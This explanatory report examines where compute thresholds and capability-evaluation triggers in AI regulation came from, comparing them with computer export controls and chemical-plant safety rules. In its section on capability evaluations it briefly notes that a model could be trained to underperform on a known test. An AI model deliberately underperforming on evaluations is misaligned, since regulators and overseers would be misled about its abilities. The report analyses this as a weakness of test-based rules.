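# Compute thresholds and capability evaluations as regulatory triggers: which policy traditions produced them

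## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) must decide which AI models a rule covers and when their developers must act. The condition that settles either question is called a *trigger*. When a model or a company meets it, a legal duty or a company commitment takes effect. For the largest models, drafters have mostly relied on two kinds of trigger. Compute thresholds depend on the amount of computation used to train a model. Evaluation-based triggers depend on what the model can do in tests, such as whether it can help an amateur make a biological weapon.

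According to one explanation, the two kinds of trigger came from different groups. Regulators with backgrounds in export control or industrial safety count things, such as chips, operations per second or tonnes of chlorine, and on their own they would have written only compute thresholds for AI. The evaluation-based triggers came from the *AI safety community*, meaning the researchers, non-profits, funders and laboratory staff who organised around severe risks from advanced AI before governments regulated them. Parts of this explanation can be checked and others are close to guesswork, and the two are easy to confuse unless the terms are used carefully.

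### What a compute threshold measures

An *input metric* measures what goes into a product or a site, such as spending, chip performance or the tonnes of a chemical in a tank. The most important one in AI rules is *training compute*, which Heim and Koessler (2024) define in *Training Compute Thresholds* as the total number of operations it takes to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A total in FLOP is easy to confuse with a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. One Nvidia A100 AI chip performs at most 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week.

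Developers can arrive at the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they actually reached. They can also work from the design. A language model consists of parameters, which are adjustable numbers, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study of the same name for the EU's Joint Research Centre, explain the standard shortcut. Running one token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

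training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and below the threshold of 10^26 in the US executive order of October 2023.

The answer is fairly robust. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models accept estimates within 30%, and an error of that size would put the figure between 2.5 and 4.7 × 10^25, still between the two thresholds. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a real model of almost the same size, comes out at 3.8 × 10^25 by the shortcut and 4.06 × 10^25 when Erben and colleagues calculate it in detail. A calculation from hardware is also consistent with the estimate. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak near 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of peak,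 a cluster of that size would need about nine weeks to perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is an ordinary length for a large training run.

Calculating training compute still takes some judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run that gives a model its general abilities. EU rules also count fine-tuning (shorter training afterwards, for particular tasks or behaviour) and the production of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. When a developer trains a model on the output of another, the European Commission leaves out the compute that went into the other model, so a modest model trained on the output of a very large one may stay under the threshold. But once the definition is fixed, two competent engineers with the same records should reach similar figures.

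### What a capability evaluation measures

A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do. In this field, it mostly tests whether the model can help cause serious harm. A *capability threshold* is the level of tested ability at which stronger safeguards or restrictions are required. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that yield a score. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which testers look for weaknesses using whatever methods they think will work.

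Suppose a rule sets the threshold at 60% on a set of questions about handling dangerous viruses, and two evaluators test the 400-billion-parameter model. One asks the public version each question once and records 45%, with the model often refusing to answer. The other has access to the underlying model, trains away the refusals, adds a search tool, allows ten attempts at each question and records 70%. In this invented example, the same model falls below the threshold in one evaluation and above it in the other. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, results can shift with small changes in prompting, test questions leak into training data, and no standard specifies when during development to test. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a known test. A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one, because it is much harder to show that a model lacks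 an ability than to show that it has one.

Improvements made after pre-training barely change the compute count. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at usually about 1% of pre-training compute, yet cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. For the model in the example, an extra 1% raises the count from 3.60 × 10^25 to 3.64 × 10^25 FLOP. An improvement equivalent to five times the compute would make it perform like a model trained with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is also above the higher threshold, but a regulator who looks only at the count would not notice the change.

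### Coverage and action

Compute is easy to measure but less closely tied to danger than test results, which are hard to determine precisely. A law can use both, because it can have two kinds of trigger. A *coverage trigger* determines which models or developers the law applies to. An *action trigger* determines when a developer already covered must do more, such as add safeguards or delay a release. For example, a law might use compute as the coverage trigger, applying to every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the virus test as the action trigger, forbidding release of any covered model that passes it until the developer has added protections.

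Heim and Koessler recommend roughly this division, with compute as an "initial filter" that triggers light, reversible duties, and later capability tests that trigger more burdensome ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) assigns the same roles. Timing is a large part of the reason. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer knows it will cross a compute threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run starts, but nobody can test a model before it exists.

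"Compute-based law" and "evaluation-based law" are therefore poor labels, because each law has to be classified both by what determines its coverage and by what triggers action under it. Someone who looks only at coverage will find compute nearly everywhere and conclude that the safety community contributed little, while looking only at action may lead to the opposite conclusion.

Two legal forms are also hard to classify. One is the *rebuttable presumption*, a legal conclusion that follows automatically from a number but that the regulated party may disprove with evidence. If test results can serve as that evidence, the number stands in for a judgement about capability. The other is a duty to test. A statute may require every covered developer to run evaluations but attach no consequence to the score, in which case the duty should not count as an evaluation-based trigger.

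The two-stage design is also older than AI rules. Heim and Koessler cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and does a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks it creates. Neither example involves testing a product for dangerous abilities, but both show that a drafter didn't need contact with AI safety researchers to think of using an easily measured number to decide when a closer assessment is required.

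### Two claims in one

The explanation at issue contains two claims, and each can fail without the other.

The *repertoire claim* is that two policy traditions, export control and industrial safety, yield only input metrics. A *policy tradition* is a body of regulatory practice, with its agencies, legal forms and experts, from which drafters borrow. Because of the word "only", a single established rule in either tradition that makes a duty depend on tested performance would refute the claim. A weaker version, that these traditions lean towards inputs, could still be true if there were several such rules.

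Early evidence suggests that "only" is too strong. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation guidance from 1988, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Both figures are limits on estimated harm, not on inputs, but neither is a test of what a product can do, so they weaken the strict claim without refuting it.

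The *origin claim* is that evaluation-based triggers for AI came from the safety community, and would otherwise have appeared later or not at all. Who came first is a matter of record. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies with capability thresholds, while regulators had yet to use any. A policy in which a developer commits to test its models and ties safeguards to the results is called a *frontier safety policy*. No document can settle what regulators would have written if those policies had never existed. The evidence may well support "later" but not "never", which is a much stronger claim.

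The origin claim could be false even if the repertoire claim is true, because drafters might have borrowed from another tradition, such as medicines regulation, where regulators have judged drugs on trial results for decades. The origin claim could also be true even if the repertoire claim is false and industrial safety had many usable tests, because it's possible that nobody thought of applying them to AI until safety researchers did.

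### Three kinds of evidence

Rules that predate the AI safety community are the most direct evidence on the repertoire claim, since nobody in that community can have influenced them. They are easy to cherry-pick, however, because regulatory history is large enough to supply examples of both input metrics, such as schedules of chemical tonnages, and tests, such as aircraft certification. Regulators also chose their metrics partly for convenience. An inspector can weigh chlorine, but nobody can measure a model's danger that directly, so how an agency regulated chlorine is a weak guide to how it would regulate a model. Old rules therefore show which tools a tradition had, but not which of them its officials would have chosen for AI models.

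Documented authorship covers named drafters, advisers' other employers, consultation responses and the sources that officials cite. It bears on the origin claim, and its hazard is that documents record contact far more reliably than influence. Lennart Heim shows the problem. He co-wrote the 2024 defence of compute thresholds at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, and then the 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, whose authors advised raising the EU line from 10^25 to 10^26. That is good evidence of access to EU officials. It is no evidence about where 10^25 came from, because the Act already contained that figure. (It also means that the two works are not independent witnesses on the merits of compute thresholds.)

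Authorship may also be evidence against the explanation. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, who argued for capability thresholds, worked at the same Oxford centre. If one small group promoted both kinds of trigger, compute thresholds for AI came less clearly from the export-control tradition than the explanation requires.

The remaining evidence, and the closest thing to an experiment, comes from regulators who had little contact with the community. If officials without advisers from that community arrived at evaluation-based triggers on their own, the word "never" in the claim would be hard to defend.

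The most serious hazard is that ideas can spread without the people who had them. Once a company has published a frontier safety policy, officials anywhere can read it. Officials also copy on purpose. Heim and Koessler advised that the EU Act should use the same term for computing operations as the American order, so that regulators on both sides could cooperate. They also noted that an early draft of a Chinese AI law listed training compute among its criteria for "critical AI". Its drafters may have come up with this independently or read foreign drafts. If five laws have the same trigger, four of them may be copies of the first. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who asked in the late 1880s how many of a colleague's supposedly separate cases had a common source.

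There are too few laws to test the claim statistically. Dates help a little, since a rule older than the first published policies cannot have borrowed from them. Wording also helps, because if a law repeats the figure 10^26 exactly, its drafters probably consulted an earlier law. Departures are more informative than matches. For example, a regulator who knew about capability thresholds but still used only an input metric is better evidence of a tradition's influence than one who adopted both.

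The counterfactual depends on whether anyone outside the community had the tool, a reason to use it and the authority to do so. The reason, at least, was emerging. Erben and colleagues report that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, as developers put more computation into later training and into generating answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute budget for its R1 model on training after the main run. A regulator relying only on a compute threshold would eventually have encountered this problem, and testing the model is an obvious remedy. This suggests that regulators would still have turned to capability evaluations without the community, only later, although that is an inference.

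It also suggests a rival explanation in which tradition hardly matters. Perhaps anyone who has to regulate these models ends up using compute to decide which models to cover, because it is known early, and tests to decide when developers must act, because compute is too crude to justify holding a product back. If tradition determines the choice, an agency with a long background in export control should use input metrics even to decide when a developer must delay a release, whereas if the task determines it, the same agency should switch to tests for that decision.

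## Export controls on computers, chips and model weights

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (until 2002 the Bureau of Export Administration) runs most of the controls on products with both civilian and military uses. Since the early 1990s, the bureau has decided which computers need a licence mainly by how many operations they can perform per second, so its record ought to be the best evidence for the repertoire claim.

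### From named machines to MTOPS

When the United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to coordinate their supercomputer exports, they kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines by name, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study of American computer controls. A new machine came under control if it exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second. The two governments never published the terms, and manufacturers came to regard the licensing decisions as arbitrary. In 1991 the governments replaced the list with a common threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

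MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. The formula behind it, composite theoretical performance, combined a computer's calculating speed with the length of the numbers it handled and, to a lesser extent, its internal bandwidth. The figure was "theoretical" because it was calculated from the hardware alone, without running any software. MTOPS is a rate, like a chip's speed in FLOP per second, rather than a total number of operations.

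In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Sellers needed no licence for Tier 1, which was mostly Western Europe and Japan. They needed one to sell computers above 10,000 MTOPS to Tier 2, which included Latin America and much of Asia. For Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, the threshold was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers or anyone suspected of weapons proliferation. The government allowed almost no computer exports to Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea.

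Even then, a computer's performance rating did not always determine whether its export needed a licence. A seller with a 5,000-MTOPS machine and a Chinese customer also had to work out whether the customer was military. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, pointed out that sometimes only the US government had the information needed to tell. Licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Meanwhile, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

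The line then rose quickly. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress, give most of the steps:

| Year | Line in MTOPS | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
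| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000 | Tier 3 |
| 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 |
| 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) attributed the October 2000 increase to "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry", and the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) gave much the same reason for raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS seventeen months later. The Tier 3 limit rose 27-fold from 1996 to 2002, doubling about every fifteen months. Most new desktop computers in 2004 had ratings between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 rule many of them would have needed a licence for export to a civilian buyer in Moscow.

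Congress made the threshold harder to abandon with a 1997 statute. It required exporters to give notice before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries, and required the President to submit a written report justifying any increase in the threshold. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending controls on these computers because no meaningful standard for them remained, but he kept the controls because the statute required them.

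### How the Stanford study justified a threshold

The 1996 thresholds came largely from *Building on the Basics*, a study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. *Building on the Basics* starts from three premises, all of which must be true for a computer control to make sense. There must be important national security problems that nobody can solve properly without a powerful computer. Some countries of concern must have the scientific and military skill to work on those problems. And governments must be able to keep those countries from getting the computers.

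The threshold must be high enough for governments to enforce the control. To find this minimum, the researchers looked for the most powerful computer that governments could no longer keep track of, judging each model by its size, the number sold, the sales channels and how easily an owner could upgrade it. They assumed that a model escapes control about two years after it goes on sale. They also checked what Russia, China and India could build themselves. They put the minimum at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS for mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997.

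The upper bound comes from the military problems. The researchers asked people working on these problems which was the smallest computer that could solve them in a useful time, then looked up its MTOPS rating. In weather forecasting, for example, a workstation of about 200 MTOPS could run a global model with a resolution of 120 km. Planning an air operation takes a finer forecast, and a tactical model with a resolution of 45 km required more than 10,000 MTOPS. The American armed services were using Cray machines rated at 10,625 MTOPS for these forecasts and considered them barely adequate.

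The researchers plotted some 600 applications in research, design and testing, and found that a large number needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, a level of computing power anyone could buy. The computing needed to design a nuclear weapon that would explode could not be controlled either. Above the lower bound, applications clustered, with research problems at about 7,000 MTOPS and military operations at about 10,000. A sensible threshold sits just below a cluster, because one just above it would free every application in the cluster from control at once.

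This let them compare options:

- A line between 5,000 and 7,000 would give up very few applications that were not already lost.
- Between 7,000 and 10,000, the United States would release computers good enough for work on acoustic sensors and some kinds of radar.
- Between 10,000 and 15,000, it would also release military weather prediction and simulations of nuclear blasts.
- A line at 4,200 to 5,000 would soon be obsolete, but it might be useful as a "regulatory trigger" that led officials to investigate individual sales more closely.

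The last option is very close to the "initial filter" that Heim and Koessler proposed for AI models almost thirty years later.

In this debate, 10,000 MTOPS was a proxy for what a computer could be used to do, such as forecasting the weather well enough to plan an air assault. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise treats training compute as a proxy for what a model may be able to do. The Stanford researchers could name the applications and find people who already ran them, but a regulator who sets a training threshold for models that do not exist yet has no users to consult.

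GAO found no empirical evidence for the claim that computers below the lower bound were uncontrollable. The study also covered only American military uses, although its sponsors had asked what countries of concern could do with the machines. Its principal author replied that the government did not collect the data. Officials used the study's findings to set the tiers, but they could not explain how they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, a level that was impossible to enforce according to the study.

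The missing assessment of other countries matters most if the threshold is meant to track danger, because a country can become able to do more with the same computer. In June 1998 the Department of Energy concluded that a computer's value to a nuclear weapons programme depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on having good test data. India and Pakistan had just tested nuclear devices, and the department thought they might now make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS.

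The proxy also became less reliable over time. Goodman and colleagues observed that the computing needed for a given problem tends to fall as programmers find better methods, which is also one of the standard objections to fixed training-compute thresholds. Owners could also buy a machine below the threshold and add processors later, although GAO found no evidence that countries of concern had done so. In 1998, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a follow-up by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, judged the controls still viable but much weakened. It had become hard to find an application that was extremely important, within reach of a country of concern, and dependent on a computer that governments could still control.

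### The new formula of 2006

Raising the control threshold could not fix the flaws in the MTOPS formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS after the 40 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, had agreed on a successor. MTOPS gave credit for operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do very quickly for video and sound. This could overstate a machine's scientific usefulness by as much as a factor of two. MTOPS also rated clusters of ordinary processors as highly as vector supercomputers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and mattered more for military work.

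The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, and multiplies the peak rate by a weight:

adjusted peak performance = weight × peak rate in trillions of operations per second

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, and the licence threshold was 0.75. A vector machine with a peak of one trillion operations per second scored 0.9 and needed a licence, while an ordinary cluster with the same peak scored 0.3 and could be 2.5 times as fast before it reached the threshold.

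The weights are relevant to the repertoire claim because they came partly from tests. Officials looked at how the two kinds of machine performed on real applications and on High Performance Linpack, a benchmark that times a computer as it solves a large system of equations. They also used Defense and Energy Department benchmarks to choose 0.75. The regulators evaluated performance once, when they designed the rule, and exporters afterwards only had to multiply by the weights.

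Some proposals since 1999 would have tracked real performance more closely by taking account of memory or of the connections between processors, and another would simply have counted processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported that every alternative was hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. These objections reflect a preference for rules that companies can apply without dispute.

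Not every number in these rules reflects a careful judgment. For some lesser controls, the bureau found a chip that matched the old threshold, applied the new formula to it and rounded up. One of those old thresholds was 6 MTOPS, about the level of Intel's 386 processor from 1985.

### AI chips: the rules of 2022 and 2023

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia to obtain licences before selling its A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any future chip roughly equal to the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. The bureau published general rules in October. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on a new performance measure and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, which was exactly the speed of the A100's links. The thresholds appear to be based on that one product,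 and the bureau published no counterpart to the Stanford list of applications and their computing needs.

The measure, which the 2023 rules call total processing performance, multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the A100 at 16 bits:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The chip can do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, but the score stays the same:

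624 × 8 = 4,992

A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by quoting the speed at a different number length. Including short numbers also reversed part of the 2006 reform. Officials had dropped them from the formula because they had little to do with the scientific computing that worried officials at the time. But developers train AI models mostly with short numbers, so a formula for AI chips had to include them.

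Nvidia soon had a chip that it could sell in China without a licence. The A800 calculated as fast as the A100 and also scored 4,992, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, and the A800's links were too slow to meet one of them.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition on link speed, which brought the A800 under the controls. It also added *performance density*, the total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from assembling the same power from many small chips. Chips scoring below 4,800 could now need a licence or advance notice to the government if they scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

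Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a peak of 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and an area of 814 square millimetres:

148 × 16 = 2,368

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

Nvidia's H20 chip was just below both export-control thresholds. But its memory was faster than the H100's, and fast memory is especially valuable when a trained model generates answers. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would also need a licence to export the H20 and chips that matched its memory or link speed. By that summer the government was prepared to grant the licences.

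The redesigns are a fair reason to criticize input metrics, because a company will design its products to fall just under any threshold it can calculate. However, developers can also game a test that they know in advance.

### Model weights: the AI Diffusion rule

A model's *weights* are the numerical values it learns during training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion rule. It placed the first general export control on the weights of advanced models.

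The rule covered closed model weights, those the developer had not published, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. The bureau intended to refuse most licence applications, but exempted many transfers to companies based in the United States and in eighteen allied countries and partners. For chips, the rule brought back something like the tiers of the 1990s. A large middle group of countries would each receive a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, equal to roughly 50,000 H100 chips at about 15,830 units each.

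Open weights, which anyone can download, were exempt regardless of training compute. Export law generally doesn't cover published information, and requiring a licence can't undo the spread of a file that is already on computers around the world. The bureau also exempted any closed model less powerful than the most advanced open one, even if its training compute had exceeded 10^26. As with the Stanford study's lower bound, there was no point in controlling anything below the level that foreigners could get anyway, and that level would rise over time.

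The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. The department complained that the rule burdened companies and insulted countries in the middle group. It did not object to training compute as a measure, so the withdrawal is no evidence that officials had lost faith in it. The withdrawal also meant that nobody found out how the control on weights would have worked in practice.

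Still, the rule is the best evidence in this history for the influence of policy tradition. An export-control agency used a compute count as the action trigger for a severe restriction, though it almost certainly knew that capability thresholds were an alternative. Several leading developers had already published such thresholds, the US AI Safety Institute was testing models in the same department, and the bureau itself had proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 that would have collected the results of developers' safety tests.

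Two things weaken the inference. The figure of 10^26 had already appeared in the executive order of October 2023, so the bureau was at least partly following an existing American number. It also had a practical reason to prefer a count of operations. Exporting weights without a required licence is illegal, so exporters must be able to tell beforehand whether they need one. A company could work this out from its own records of training compute, whereas in January 2025 there was no agreed capability test that could settle it.

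### Whether a missile's range is an input

The repertoire claim fits the export rules on computers and AI fairly well, but it fits the wider tradition of export control less well. In 1987 seven governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement to restrict exports of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Its strictest category covers complete rockets and drones able to carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. The usual explanation is that 500 kg was the assumed weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 km the distance that would matter strategically in a small theatre of war. Members start from a strong presumption that they will refuse such exports.

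Range is a measure of a missile's capability, unlike inputs such as the mass of its propellant or the amount of metal in its casing. The regime also counts what a missile could do, even if its owner has never tried it. It defines range by the trajectory that takes the missile furthest, in a standard atmosphere with no wind, and takes account of the trade-off between payload and distance. A missile that carries 800 kg over 250 km therefore belongs in the strictest category if it could carry 500 kg over 320 km.

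Range measures what a missile can do, much as the score on a virus-handling test measures what a model can do. But it resembles training compute in how officials find it out, because engineers can calculate it from the design without a launch. That is probably why governments could agree on the figure. It also makes the figure easy to design around. Russia has offered an export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg.

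The objection has some force against the stricter test for the repertoire claim, which requires a duty that depends on *tested* performance. Export controls on machine tools meet that test. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate controls on nuclear-related exports, lists certain computer-controlled lathes if they can position a tool to within 6 micrometres, because such machines can make parts for weapons and centrifuges. Manufacturers measure this accuracy under an international standard, ISO 230-2. They may test every machine, or measure five of the same model and declare the average. Whether an exporter needs a licence can therefore depend on the result of a performance test. This refutes the claim that export control yields only input metrics, and the AI safety community played no part in creating the rule.

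Other export controls have neither a compute threshold nor a capability threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence for every destination except Canada. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021), a law firm's note, the rule applied to software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition system, for this analysis. The rule defined the software by its functions, which included letting a user mark objects such as vehicles or houses in an image and then train the network to find more of them. It did not mention how much computation the training took or how accurate the network had to be.

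This case does not fully support either side of the argument. It shows that export officials could regulate AI software without an input metric in January 2020, before any company had published a frontier safety policy. But they used a list of functions, which is not a capability threshold because it sets no level of performance and requires no test. Such a list works when a product has one purpose. A general-purpose language model can write poetry and may also be able to help with a weapon, so describing its functions would not distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

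End-use controls depend on what the exporter knows about the customer rather than on the product's characteristics. Under American rules that date from the early 1990s, an exporter who knows that an item will go into a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme needs a licence even for an ordinary laptop. Governments can also act by direct order, as the United States did with Nvidia in August 2022 and again in 2026, when it used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticises the shutdown for its lack of published criteria.

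De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, also suggests why numbers are so prominent in the published rules. Export-control agencies have long published simple thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computers, so that companies can work out their obligations, while the government's methods of assessment stay classified. If that is right, the published regulations contain mostly input metrics because agencies were willing to disclose them. The Stanford study offers a rare public view of the assessment methods.

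The weaker claim, that this tradition leans towards inputs, holds up better for computing than for export control as a whole. MTOPS, adjusted peak performance, total processing performance and the 10^26 threshold are all counts of operations. Counting operations was natural for computers and chips, because officials feared a weapon or military operation to which the computer was only an input. A model's weights are more like a missile, since the model itself might supply the dangerous ability. Following the closest precedent would therefore have meant setting a threshold for what the model can do, but the bureau still chose to count operations.

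A likely reason is that the other capability thresholds came with an agreed way to calculate or measure them. Engineers can calculate a missile's range from its design, and two laboratories that follow the ISO standard should get nearly the same accuracy for a lathe. None of these older controls made a licence depend on a test as open-ended as a language model evaluation, where two teams can reach opposite results.

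## Chemical and industrial safety rules

Chemical safety regulators have more agreed tests than export officials do. A laboratory can measure the temperature at which a liquid's vapour will catch fire, or the dose that kills half of a group of rats, and a second laboratory should get a similar result. The main rules for chemical plants still start with the weight of the chemicals on site.

### How the Seveso Directive adds up tonnes

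In July 1976 an accident at a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released dioxin, a highly toxic chemical. The European Community adopted a directive on major industrial accidents in 1982. Its current successor, *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), is still called the Seveso Directive.

An annex lists named substances, such as chlorine, and hazard categories for the rest, such as substances that give off flammable gas when they touch water. Each entry has two quantities, which are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine and 50 and 200 tonnes for anhydrous ammonia. A site that holds the lower quantity is in the lower tier, and its operator must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. The operator of a site that holds the upper quantity must also produce a safety report and an emergency plan.

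An operator could store a little less than the limit of many different substances, so the directive also adds up fractions. For each substance, the operator divides the tonnage on site by the quantity in the annex. The directive applies if the fractions add up to 1 or more. Take a site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia:

6/10 + 25/50 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

The site is in the lower tier, although neither substance reaches its own threshold. The operator then repeats the sum with the upper quantities:

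6/25 + 25/200 = 0.24 + 0.125 = 0.365

This sum is well below 1, so the operator does not have to write a safety report. Operators do the calculation separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, so they don't add one substance's toxicity to another's flammability. Chlorine and ammonia are both poisonous to breathe, so they belong in the same sum.

### The tests behind the tonnes

If a substance has no entry of its own, its quantity threshold depends on its hazard category, which is based on laboratory tests. The threshold therefore combines an input metric with test results. Under EU classification rules, a substance belongs in the most toxic category if the dose that kills half the test animals when swallowed is at most 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and in the second category if that dose is above 5 and up to 50 milligrams. The Seveso quantities are 5 and 20 tonnes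 for the first category, and 50 and 200 tonnes for the second.

For the same tonnage of a chemical, a toxicity test result can determine whether the directive applies. If a plant stores 20 tonnes of a new liquid with no other hazards, it is in the upper tier if the lethal dose is 4 milligrams per kilogram, but outside the directive if the dose is 6 milligrams per kilogram.

Regulators keep these results up to date. In one decision, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) ordered a company to submit missing information about a substance and use it to update the substance's classification. A change of category can change the quantity at which Seveso applies.

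One entry in the annex also names the test that decides whether its thresholds apply. It sets thresholds of 5,000 and 10,000 tonnes for certain compound fertilisers containing ammonium nitrate, but only if they can keep decomposing without external heat. A laboratory puts a sample in a wire-mesh trough half a metre long, heats one end, removes the heat and checks how far the decomposition spreads. If it spreads through the whole sample, the fertiliser counts towards the threshold. The rule makes a legal duty depend on how a product behaves in a test, and it is more than a decade older than the first frontier safety policies.

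That is enough to refute the strict form of the repertoire claim for industrial safety, but it still differs greatly from a capability evaluation as AI developers practise it. Most operators never run a test for Seveso purposes. They look up the classification, weigh what they have and calculate the total, much as exporters multiplied by the weights in the 2006 computer formula.

### The American list

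The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its process safety management standard in 1992. It had begun work on the standard after several disasters, including the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed an estimated 2,000 people within a short time. The standard requires employers to run a safety programme with fourteen elements, among them a systematic analysis of what could go wrong in each process.

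The Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (2020) applies to any process that involves a listed chemical at or above its threshold quantity. OSHA's *List of Highly Hazardous Chemicals, Toxics and Reactives* sets the threshold at 10,000 pounds for anhydrous ammonia and 150 pounds for acrolein, a poisonous liquid. Each threshold applies separately, and the fractions for different chemicals are not added together. A plant with 9,000 pounds of ammonia and 140 pounds of acrolein would score 0.90 + 0.93 = 1.83 by the Seveso method, but neither chemical would bring it under the American standard.

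The standard also covers 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid, even if the chemical is not on the list. A liquid counts as flammable if a laboratory test shows that its flash point, the lowest temperature at which its vapour will ignite, is low enough. OSHA was therefore willing to define a whole class of chemicals by a test result when the test was simple and widely accepted.

OSHA took a different approach to *reactive* chemicals, which can explode or suddenly release heat or gas, alone or in contact with something else. It adopted the chemicals rated 3 or 4 in a 1975 National Fire Protection Association list, which rated instability from 0 to 4. These chemicals account for 38 of the standard's 137 entries. The association had designed the ratings to help firefighters in an emergency. The ratings describe how unstable a substance is in storage, depend partly on judgement, and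 ignore reactions with chemicals other than water.

### The study of reactive chemicals

An explosion at Napp Technologies in Lodi, New Jersey, killed five workers in April 1995. Three years later, a runaway reaction at a Morton International dye plant in Paterson, New Jersey, injured nine. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which can make recommendations but cannot write rules, then studied reactive chemical accidents across the country.

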